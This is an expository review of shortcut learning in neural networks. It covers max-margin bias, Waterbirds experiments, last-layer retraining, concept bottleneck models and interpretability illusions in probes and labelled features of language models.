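A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. An example's margin is its distance from the boundary between the two answers, counted as negative if it is on the wrong side. Many boundaries can separate the same training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. If it runs long enough on separable data, it approaches the max-margin classifier, whose boundary makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

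Suppose we describe each picture with two numbers. The shape score is positive for cows and negative for camels, and the background score is +2 for grass and −2 for sand. If every cow has a shape score of exactly 1 and every camel −1, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. With weights *a* on shape and *b* on background, scaled so that *a*² + *b*² = 1, a cow on grass has a margin of *a* + 2*b* and a cow on sand has a margin of *a* − 2*b*. The smaller of the two is largest when *b* = 0. This holds even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, because the smallest margin depends on which combinations occur, not how often.

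Real pictures vary in difficulty, and a large group usually includes harder cases than a small one. Suppose the 950 cows on grass have shape scores from 1 upward, while the 50 cows on sand happen to have scores from 4 upward. The camels mirror them, with most on sand.

| Rule | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Smallest margin, usual background | Smallest margin, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
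| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Max-margin | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2 | 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 2 = 2 |

Both rules classify every training picture correctly, but using the background doubles the smallest margin. However, when a cow with a shape score of 1 stands on sand, its total is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the max-margin classifier labels it a camel. The classifier mislabels every animal on an unusual background if the animal's shape score is within 1.5 of zero. A held-out test would contain very few such animals, because unusual backgrounds and shape scores that close to zero are both rare.

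Nagarajan and colleagues found evidence of this geometry in real images. They measured how large a classifier's weights must be to give every training picture a margin of at least 1, with the margin now measured as the raw total instead of a distance. For both handwritten digits and small color photographs, the required size grew with the number of training pictures. They suspect this happens because larger samples contain more hard cases, but they don't prove it.

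Their theorem connects this growth to the cue. Let *r* be the weight size needed to separate only the exceptions (the pictures whose cue points to the wrong class), divided by the size needed to separate all the pictures, in both cases using only the intended property. In simplified form, the amount that the cue adds to or subtracts from a total is at least 1 − 2√*r* and at most 1/*r* − 1, on a scale where the smallest margin is 1. In the cow example, *r* is 1/4, the bounds are 0 and 3, and the actual amount is 0.6. The bounds are loose, but as exceptions get rarer and *r* approaches 0, the lower bound approaches 1. Reversing the cue then subtracts about 2 from a margin of about 1, which changes the answer. As *r* approaches 1, the upper bound approaches 0, so the cue's contribution does too.

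### Statistical skew

Training reaches the max-margin classifier only after unlimited time. In the earlier simple case, every cow has a shape score of 1 and every camel has −1. If the background score is +1 or −1, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but training approaches that classifier slowly.

At the start, all the weights are zero and every example has the same influence. If the background agrees with the label in a fraction *p* of the pictures, the first step changes the weight on shape in proportion to 1 and the weight on background in proportion to *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. With *p* = 0.95, the background weight is 90% as large as the shape weight after that step. Later steps correct this, but they get smaller as the error shrinks.

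This case is small enough to solve exactly. For a standard error measure (the exponential loss) and very small steps, the weights after training time *t* are:

*a* = ½ ln[(1 + 2*pt*)(1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)]

*b* = ½ ln[(1 + 2*pt*) / (1 + 2(1 − *p*)*t*)]

With *p* = 0.95, the background weight is 37% of the shape weight at *t* = 100, 18% at *t* = 10,000 and 11% at *t* = 1,000,000. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in general, the cue's relative influence falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, and more slowly when the cue is more predictive. In this example the shape weight always stays larger, so the background weight causes mistakes only if the new pictures have a stronger background signal or weaker evidence from shape.

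To isolate the effect in neural networks, the researchers made two copies of a set of images, one with a cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that disagreed. They trained one network on this balanced set. For another, they duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so the geometry stayed the same, but the network trained on the skewed set was more vulnerable to changes in the cue. This happened with both digits and color photographs.

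The two skews are a complete explanation only for linear classifiers on these easy tasks. In another of the team's experiments, most pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. A network lost at least 20 percentage points of accuracy when every test picture was greenish. The researchers trace this to a less visible correlation between the label and the difference between two color channels, and they conclude that no single mechanism explains all such failures.

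### Memorizing the exceptions

A classifier that relies on a cue can still fit its training data by memorizing the examples where the cue disagrees with the label. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows this with inputs of 300 numbers. One number equals the label. Another is a cue that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is ten times as large. The other 298 are random noise.

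A linear classifier trained on 1,000 such examples got all of them right, but it scored below 40%, worse than guessing, on new examples in which the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It was right on about 90% of the new examples where the cue agreed and about 30% of those where it didn't. During training, it had used the cue for most examples and identified the exceptions by their individual noise, which is no help with new examples.

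Puli and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in models with fewer weights than training examples, such as this classifier, which had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Researchers often blame shortcuts on models that have more weights than examples and can therefore memorize freely. Puli and colleagues instead attribute the effect to training that favors large margins, since a big cue gives most examples a large margin without requiring large weights. They also designed error measures that penalize margins above a threshold, which reduced reliance on cues in several image and text tasks. The outcome therefore depends on the training method as well as the data.

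### Simple cues and available cues

In these linear examples, a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes by either the cue or the intended property. Often, though, the cue is simpler. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measure simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs. In one of their datasets, a single threshold on one input number gives the right class 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers determines the class perfectly, but its values fall into seven bands that alternate between the classes, so classifying by it takes several thresholds.

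Networks with one or two hidden layers scored about 95% on this dataset. When the researchers shuffled the simple number across examples, accuracy fell to 50%. Shuffling all the other numbers had no effect, so the networks relied on the imperfect cue alone. The same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed the simple number from the data, so the banded numbers were not too hard to learn. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs solved the problem.

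The effect also appeared with images. The researchers stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck, so that either half gave the answer. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The gap in difficulty between the digit and the vehicle is extreme. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the early evidence came from partly artificial datasets like this one, whose separate properties are easy to identify. They define the bias in general terms and establish it for networks with one hidden layer.

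Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a property. Predictivity is how reliably the property indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily the network can extract the property from the input, which depends on things like its size in the picture or how much computation is needed to recover it. They generated data in which they could set the two independently.

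When two properties were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. They also relied more on a less predictive cue when it was sufficiently more available. In one setting, the cue was right 85% of the time and the intended property 90%, but the cue's signal was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the cue more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more than shallow ones. In a version of the test that used pictures of a colored square and a larger colored circle, an ordinary image network also relied too much on the circle.

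They also analyzed very wide networks with one hidden layer, using several approximations. If the hidden units are linear, availability creates no bias. With ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the network is more sensitive to the property with the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the strength of the property's signal and *μ* rises with its predictivity. *μ* is about 1.04 for a property that is right 85% of the time and 1.28 for one that is right 90% of the time, so the 85% property needs a signal only about 1.24 times as strong to have more influence.

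A cue's availability and predictiveness are harder to separate outside such constructed data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a cue's availability in trained models rose as the cue became more predictive.

The result for linear networks may not carry over to probes, even though probes are usually linear. Puli and colleagues also used a linear classifier, and it failed badly. Their data included hundreds of noise dimensions in which the classifier could memorize exceptions. In the data of Hermann and colleagues, the inputs contained only the cue and the intended property, and neither predicted the label perfectly. A probe that reads thousands of activations and trains on a thousand prompts is closer to the setup of Puli and colleagues.

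### From correlation to failure

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, uses a model small enough to solve with formulas to show that a correlation in the training data does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, or that a model using one will fail. People often assume both.

Each input has two parts, an intended signal and a cue, and each part indicates one of two labels. A linear classifier learns how much weight to give each part, with a penalty on large weights. If the intended signal is always right and the cue is usually right, training gives some weight to the cue but always less than to the intended signal. The classifier therefore follows the intended signal whenever the two disagree, so it makes no mistakes even if the cue reverses.

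The outcome changes when the intended signal is also imperfect. Suppose that it is right 77.5% of the time, as in Li's simulations:

1. The cue correlates with the label if it is right more than 50% of the time in training.
2. Training selects the rule "follow the cue" if the cue is right more often than the intended signal, here more than 77.5% of the time. In the simulations it is right 90% of the time.
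3. That rule does worse than the intended one on new data only if the cue is now right less than 77.5% of the time, and worse than guessing only if it is right less than 50% of the time.

Li tested the same training setup on two new sources. In one, the cue was right 35% of the time, so the cue rule did worse than a coin toss. In the other, the cue was right 85% of the time, and the cue rule did better than the intended rule. The training data was the same in both cases, so knowing that a model uses a cue isn't enough to tell whether it will fail.

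The model leaves out everything that caused the failures in the earlier examples, including hard cases, noise to memorize and differences in availability. This is why a perfect intended signal always wins here but not in the work of Shah, Puli or their colleagues. The threshold in the second step may still apply more widely if "right 77.5% of the time" describes how reliably the learner, rather than a person, detects the intended property. A person sees at once that a passage is a threat, but a learner that detects threats unreliably is in the same position as one with a noisy signal.

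### Waterbirds and swapped backgrounds

Planted-cue experiments test these ideas on photographs, using datasets in which researchers know the cue and control how often it agrees with the label. The standard example is Waterbirds, from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds are in front of a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land, the rarest combination.

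The researchers took a 50-layer image network pretrained on other photographs and trained it further on these pictures. They measured average accuracy, weighted to match the mix of pictures in training, and worst-group accuracy, which is the network's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

| Training | Average accuracy, new pictures | Worst-group accuracy, training pictures | Worst-group accuracy, new pictures |
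|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |

Average accuracy hides the problem because the rare groups barely affect it. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training pictures, so a network could get every one of them wrong and still average almost 99%. A rule based only on the background would average 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. After one pass through the training data, the network behaves much like that rule. With longer training it classifies every exception in the training set correctly, but only 60% of new pictures in the worst group. This fits Puli and colleagues' account, in which a classifier uses the cue for most examples and memorizes many of the others. But the network did learn something about birds, since 60% is far above the zero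 that the background alone would give.

The same team found similar gaps in data without a planted cue. In a task where a language model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, "never" and other negations tend to appear when the answer is "contradiction". Average accuracy was 82.5%, and worst-group accuracy was 65.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues reduced the gap on Waterbirds by training for the worst group instead of the average. Together with the strong weight penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6%, with average accuracy at 96.6%. The method requires someone to identify the cue and record its value for every training picture. Worst-group accuracy measures only a network's answers. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* examines what such networks represent by retraining their last layer on data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

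Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether availability explains the result. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. The network was far more sensitive to the background than the statistically best classifier would be. Making the background less available, by enlarging the bird, covering parts of the background or removing its color, improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background conflicted.

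Objects and backgrounds are less strongly correlated in ordinary photographs than in Waterbirds, and networks trained on ordinary photographs rely less on the background, but still substantially. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of the ImageNet photo collection into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds, taken from pictures of either the same class or random classes. Pasting damages the image in both cases, so the difference in accuracy between the two isolates the effect of a misleading background.

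The difference was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. The smaller difference in the second group did not seem to come from either the larger dataset or the finer classes. Networks trained on backgrounds alone identified the class in 40% to 50% of pictures, compared with 11% for guessing, so backgrounds do carry information about the class. In a search for worst-case backgrounds, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a network give the background's class, but random backgrounds caused far fewer errors.

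Training a network on objects with random backgrounds broke the correlation and almost removed the network's reliance on backgrounds. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five test sets with different backgrounds, although it did somewhat worse on the original pictures.

### When the cue is never wrong

If no training example separates the cue from the intended property, both rules fit perfectly and the learner's inductive bias alone determines which one it learns, as with the stars and moons. A large set of experiments on text measured which property is learned in such cases. In one, the training passages were either computer code with Spanish text or English prose. The researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and code with English text, and found that it had learned to detect the language rather than the code.

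They ran the same contest for 663 pairs drawn from 37 properties, including capital letters, emotional tone, harmful advice and lying. For each pair they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and also fitted a linear probe to its activations, averaged over the passage. The results were consistent enough to give each property a single rating, like a chess player's. They call this rating "feature strength", where "feature" means a property of the text. For contests left out of the rating calculation, the difference between the two properties' ratings predicted the winner 92% of the time for fine-tuning and 97% for probes.

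Language and the replacement of letters with digits were among the strongest properties, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (going along with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. A probe trained to detect lying would therefore tend to learn almost any stronger property that always accompanied the lies in its training data.

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the ranking. Suppose that one property shifts the average activation by a vector *u* when present and by −*u* when absent, and that another does the same with *v*. If the two always occur together in training, the classes differ along *u* + *v*, and a simple probe uses that direction. A new passage with only the first property has a shift of *u* − *v*, so its score is:

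(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|²

The probe relies on whichever property moves the activations further. That distance is what Hermann and colleagues would call the property's availability to the probe, and the language model determines it before anyone collects labels.

This makes probes hard to correct. When the researchers made the losing property more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, only one of the 663 probe contests changed its winner. Describing the intended property in the prompt often helped the fine-tuned model but barely affected the probe. Adding counterexamples worked better for both, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations in full, labeled according to the weaker property, the classifier handled the other correctly in 69% of cases, but most failures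 involved lying and similar behaviors.

There is reason for some caution about the results. A language model wrote most of the passages, the main tests used one small model, and results for harmfulness were better when the researchers fine-tuned a larger one. The researchers also did not review the AI-written experiment code in detail. They estimated about an 80% chance that the overall story is right, and thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

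### When to expect a shortcut

On this evidence, a shortcut is likely when three conditions hold together:

1. The cue is predictive. It goes with the label in most of the training data.
2. The cue is easy to compute. It is simpler, larger or stronger than the intended property in the form in which the learner receives the input.
3. The data seldom contradict the cue. Exceptions are absent, or so few that the learner can memorize them.

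A probe fitted to labeled prompts can easily meet all three. Suppose researchers take harmful prompts from a collection of attempted misuse and harmless ones from everyday conversations. The two sources will differ in length, tone and format, just as the COVID-19 scans differed by hospital, and any of these differences could predict the label almost perfectly. Some will change the activations more than harmfulness does. If every prompt from one source is harmful and every prompt from the other is harmless, no example contradicts the cue. A probe that reads more activations than it has training prompts can also memorize a few exceptions without changing what it mainly detects.

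However, whoever builds the probe controls the first and third conditions. Once they suspect that topic or tone is the cue, they can easily write harmless prompts about weapons and politely worded harmful ones. The second condition is harder to change because it depends on the language model's existing activations.

The conditions apply less directly to features that a language model forms while learning to predict text, since that training involves no "harm" label. Violent words are easy to detect and help predict what comes next in many passages. But the training text also includes surgical notes, war histories and polite letters from swindlers, where treating violent words as harm, or polite words as harmless, would often worsen predictions. The third condition therefore holds much less strongly for common kinds of text, though it may still hold for rare ones.

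The proofs also apply poorly to language models. The proofs about margins assume that the learner can get every training example right, but no model can predict every next word with certainty. Li's version, in which the intended signal is imperfect, is closer to language modeling, and there the learner relies on the more reliable signal. This suggests that a language model may represent both the cue and the intended property if each helps to predict some text, but none of the experiments in this section tests that directly.

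The three conditions also describe how a person names an SAE latent from the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages are all about violence, the label "harm" fits every one and comes to mind first, and the list leaves out the weaker activations that might contradict it.

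## What a network still represents when its output follows a cue

Auditing a classifier's output can't show why the classifier follows a cue. The network's activations may contain no usable information about the intended property, or they may contain it while the last layer, which is usually linear, gives more weight to the cue. In the second case, some direction in the activations may still match the label "waterbird" after a distribution shift that makes the network's output inaccurate.

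### Refitting only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether a network whose output follows the background still represents the bird. They trained an ordinary image network on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They then froze every layer except the last, which they replaced with a new linear classifier. They fitted this classifier on a small held-out set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background, so the background no longer predicted the bird. The new layer could only reweight activations that the frozen network already computed, so any gain had to come from information already in those activations.

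They did the same for three other tasks. The first was recognizing blond hair in celebrity portraits, where blond men make up only 1% of the data. The second was the sentence-contradiction task, in which negations are the cue. The third was detecting toxic comments, where the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

| Task | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
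|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, the refitted network's worst-group accuracy was slightly higher than the 91.4% reached by networks trained from start to finish for the worst group. Average accuracy fell because the background helps on the usual mix of pictures. The gains were smaller for text, and "toxic", the only value-laden label of the four, ended with the lowest worst-group accuracy. However, full training for the worst group reached only 69.9% on that task, so the limit may come from the comments or their labels rather than from the refitting.

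Another test on Waterbirds needed no refitting. The researchers trained networks on versions of the data in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. On new pictures with land or water backgrounds, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, 73.8% and 38.4%, respectively. On pictures of birds against a plain gray background, it was 94.7%, 93.7% and 94.0%. Even the network trained only on matching backgrounds classified birds about as well as the others once the misleading background was removed.

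The team also found that a network's score for a picture is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a bird adds 2 to the score for "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the picture as "landbird", even though it scored the bird correctly.

Like a probe, the last layer is a linear classifier fitted to activations using human labels. These results weaken the analogy with labeled features in one respect, since a shortcut in the output is poor evidence that the network lacks the intended feature. But they also strengthen it, since the original last layer relied on the background even though a better direction was available, and a probe fitted to similarly skewed labels could do the same.

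### What pretraining contributed

The Waterbirds networks had the advantage of earlier training on a large collection of other photographs. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured how much this mattered by refitting the last layer of a network that had never trained on Waterbirds. Its accuracy in the worst group was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for the same network after Waterbirds training. For a larger network with broader pretraining, the figures were 94.0% and 94.3%. The success of refitting on Waterbirds therefore mostly shows that pretraining had produced good bird features and that training on skewed pictures did not destroy them. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using this dataset as a main test of what networks learn.

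On the other tasks, training on the skewed data did improve the features. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and satellite images even after refitting, but the gap was much smaller for hair color.

The same study compared ordinary training with training for the worst group. On Waterbirds, the two methods scored 68.8% and 90.6% before the last layer was refitted, and 91.1% and 90.0% after. Across all the datasets, the specialized methods added at most one or two points after refitting. Most of their benefit therefore came from better last-layer weights rather than better features.

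The exception was detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, where the cue was a chest tube. Refitting the last layer often brought little improvement, which the researchers take as a sign that the original layer already weighted the activations well. This doesn't show how much information about the lung itself those activations contain, because refitting can't add information that the network never extracted.

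A language model is in some ways more like the pretrained bird networks than the networks that started from random weights. It has learned from a wide range of text before anyone fits a probe. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model, so the right direction is still there even though the probe may find the wrong one.

### When the intended property fades

Kirichenko and colleagues also looked for cases where refitting fails. They trained networks from scratch on the stacked pictures that Shah and colleagues had used. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which served as the cue, and the bottom half showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When the top digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks scored 0% in the worst group. A refitted layer could still identify the other digit or the clothing with high accuracy, but not the vehicle, which was the hardest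 of the three. When as few as 1% of the training pictures contradicted the cue, refitting came close to the best achievable accuracy in all three cases.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested which features a simple classifier, or probe, could recover from a network's activations. They compared trained networks with untrained ones, a needed control because even random weights preserve a lot of information about the input. In one test, each picture showed a large letter made of copies of a small one. A linear probe on a late layer of an untrained network could identify either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing, so a probe that beats guessing doesn't prove that the model has learned the concept.

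The researchers then trained networks to classify objects by shape, texture or color. The chosen property became easier to decode, unless its decodability was already at the maximum. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network, but a classifier could still recover them better than chance. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks favored color over shape and shape over texture. Before training, color was also the easiest to decode and texture the hardest. Sometimes the less favored property became harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

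A further experiment produced a clearer loss. The inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy property, which a linear classifier can compute. The other half contained a hard one, which depends on whether certain values differ and so requires combining them. The network relied on the easy property once it agreed with the label 80% of the time, even though the hard one agreed 90% of the time.

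Classifiers could then reliably decode the hard property only from networks that were using it, and more powerful nonlinear classifiers did little better. They could still decode single input values with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the input information without combining it into the hard property. A language model could likewise represent weapons, people and intentions without having a feature that combines them to represent harm.

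### Neurons and directions that carry the cue

Decoding shows that information is present somewhere in a layer, but not whether individual neurons separate the cue from the intended property. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) examined this in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, using photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign training pictures included a colored calibration patch, and none of the malignant ones did. When the researchers inserted patches into malignant test pictures, an 18-layer network classified only 37% of them as malignant.

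They gave each neuron in the second-to-last layer a cue score. For each of 50 pictures, they made a heatmap of the regions that influence the neuron, kept only the strongest part, and calculated what share of it fell on the patch. The score is the average of these shares, so a neuron scores 1 if its strongest region lies entirely on the patch in all 50 pictures.

The neurons' cue scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded consistently to the patch and others to the lesion, while those with intermediate scores responded to the patch in some pictures and the lesion in others. Turning off the neurons that scored above 0.7 raised accuracy on malignant pictures with patches from 37% to only 40%. Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy to 71% and set 80% of that layer's weights to zero, but the average cue score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39.

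Refitting therefore didn't work by removing the neurons most sensitive to the patch. Le and colleagues suggest that it changed how the neurons combine. A patch neuron could even be useful. If one neuron's activation is lesion + patch and another's is patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves only the lesion, so a direction can match a concept even if no single neuron does.

Removing connections throughout the network, instead of only in the last layer, raised worst-group accuracy to 73% and lowered the average cue score to 0.18. But some parts of the network were used for pictures both with and without patches. When the researchers removed the connections that handled pictures with patches, accuracy on malignant pictures without patches fell from 57% to 49%. In a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, they found no clear set of patch neurons, although refitting its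 last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 16% to 76%. The cue score is also limited because it measures only where in the picture a neuron responds, not what it responds to there.

*Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) measured the separation between directions instead of neurons. Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one dataset, most negative sentences were in capitals and most positive ones in lowercase. In another, a short prefix naming one of two speakers correlated with the label. A third task used a natural cue, the number of words two sentences share, which tends to be higher when one sentence implies the other.

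At each layer, Singh fitted one probe for the task label and one for the cue, then calculated the absolute cosine of the angle between their directions. A value of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they lie along the same line. When capitals were the cue in 99% of the training sentences, the cosine was roughly 0.25 to 0.35 in the deeper layers, and Llama's accuracy on ordinary sentences was 49.0%, compared with 93.2% when it had trained without the cue. When the speaker prefix was the cue, the cosine was at most about 0.15, and Gemma still scored 84.2%, even though a probe could detect the prefix almost perfectly. Singh concludes that a decodable cue does little damage unless its direction lines up with the task's.

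The results support this only in part. Llama's accuracy was 30 points lower without the speaker prefix than with it, despite the small cosine. This can happen because a cue's effect depends on how far it moves the activations as well as on the angle. If a cue moves them by a distance *d*, at an angle *θ* to the task direction, it changes the task score by *d* × cos *θ*. A cue with a cosine of 0.1 therefore has as much effect as one with a cosine of 0.3 if it moves the activations three times as far.

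Singh also added a training penalty that pushes the two directions apart. The penalty improved accuracy for capitals and shared words but not for the speaker prefix, although the cosine was about as low for shared words as for the prefix. The reported gains are exactly 10.0 points in all four successful cases, and the reported change is exactly −0.2 points in both unsuccessful ones. Such regularity is unusual, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

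### Units trained to match a human word

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a list of human concepts, such as "bone spurs", and then use only those predictions to produce the final answer, such as the severity of arthritis. Each concept has its own unit, and developers choose the concept's label before they train the unit to match it, as they do with a probe. The networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones.

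Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested whether concept units carry only the information their names suggest. They built networks to grade knee arthritis through a single concept unit and compared them with predictions made from the concept's true value. Predictions from the true values had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grade points, depending on the concept. Networks that learned the concept and the grade together had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their units must have carried extra information about the grade. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the unit on the concept alone.

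The team also made heatmaps for units trained on 11,788 photographs of birds. The "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird, and the "leg color" heatmaps did not highlight the leg. This happened even in units trained only on their own concept. The researchers caution that heatmap methods may be poorly suited to these networks.

The way people labeled the photographs may explain much of this. All photographs of a species had the same concept labels, regardless of what each one showed. A unit could therefore predict the leg-color label perfectly in training by recognizing the species.

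Covering parts of the picture tests the units without relying on heatmaps. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out either the body part that a concept refers to or an unrelated part. Covering the relevant part of a bird changed the unit's prediction by an average of 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.107 for an irrelevant part. In one example, the predicted tail color stayed the same with the tail hidden, because the network could infer it from the head and body. The difference was larger for everyday objects such as bowls and spoons, 0.144 against 0.095.

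Raman and colleagues prove that correlated concepts make this possible. Suppose that each of *s* other concepts can serve as a clue to tail color, that a clue is wrong at most a fraction *α* of the time, and that each clue is available in at least a fraction *β* of the pictures. A unit that uses only these clues can then have an error rate of at most:

*α* + (1 − *β*)^*s*

The second term is the chance that no clue is available, assuming the clues occur independently. With *α* = 2%, *β* = 20% and *s* = 20, the total is about 3%, so a "tail color" unit could be right in about 97% of pictures without using the tail.

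More varied data made predictions depend more on the relevant part of the picture. In artificial pictures where the shapes in different positions were independent, covering the relevant shape changed predictions by 0.500, while covering an irrelevant one changed them by only 0.052. Even with these pictures, the researchers could completely change the predictions of deep networks by searching for the most disruptive changes outside the relevant shape. Training on more combinations of concepts also made predictions more consistent between real photographs that shared a concept.

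In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards a unit for predicting a concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other things. They propose penalizing any information in the unit that isn't about the concept. Few people who label features inside language models could use this penalty, because they study models that have already been trained.

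### Labels that fit only one dataset

A label can also be wrong because a person generalized too far from the examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, describe such a case in BERT, an early language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and read the ten that activated each chosen neuron most strongly.

The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed by source. On a question-and-answer website, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. A label based on only one source would have seemed clear and convincing, but it would have failed on the others.

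Two people independently read each group of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a random sample. Both found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the random samples. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. The readers also found patterns for 82% of randomly chosen directions, so a convincing set of top examples doesn't show that a direction has a special role in the model.

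Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The four sources occupy different regions of the activation space, so the furthest points in any direction come from different kinds of text. Sentences on similar subjects also cluster together, so the top ten often share a subject even if the direction as a whole doesn't track it. Finally, people differ in how readily they find patterns.

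The researchers distinguish global concept directions, which keep their meaning everywhere, from dataset-level directions, which keep it only in the region occupied by one kind of text. To look for both, they sorted sentences into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single source, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only about 1.6% showed the same upward or downward trend in all four sources.

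That is still far more than chance would produce. Five groups can be ordered in 120 ways, one of which rises steadily and one of which falls steadily. If the sources were independent, the probability of the same trend appearing in all four by chance would be 2 × (1/120)^4, or about one in 100 million. BERT therefore has some global directions, but a pattern in one source doesn't reliably show which directions are global.

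These were ordinary neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers designed SAEs partly to separate such mixtures, so SAE latents may be mislabeled less often. But the labeling method is the same, and so is the risk of taking all the examples from one kind of text.

Detailed explanations of a model, like short labels, can become less accurate after a distribution shift. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compares language models with simplified versions that researchers use to explain them. On bracket-matching and code-completion tasks, the simplified versions matched the original models closely in-distribution but less closely after a shift. Sometimes the simplified version failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, and sometimes the reverse happened, so an explanation can make a model seem either less or more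 reliable than it is.

### Cues that nobody suspects

Most of these tests require someone to have identified the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cases where nobody has. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To select models that clearly relied on the cue, they kept only those that predicted the cue's class more than 85% of the time when the cue was added to images from other classes. They compared these with normal models that did so less than 10% of the time.

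They then tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced an answer, and concept activation, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept the user has specified with examples.

Heatmaps and concept activation could detect a model's reliance on the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew about these cues and tested for them. Reliance on the blur was difficult to detect even when they tested for it. When the researchers examined only images without the cue, as someone unaware of it would, none of the methods reliably distinguished the faulty models from the normal ones. Heatmaps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that didn't use it.

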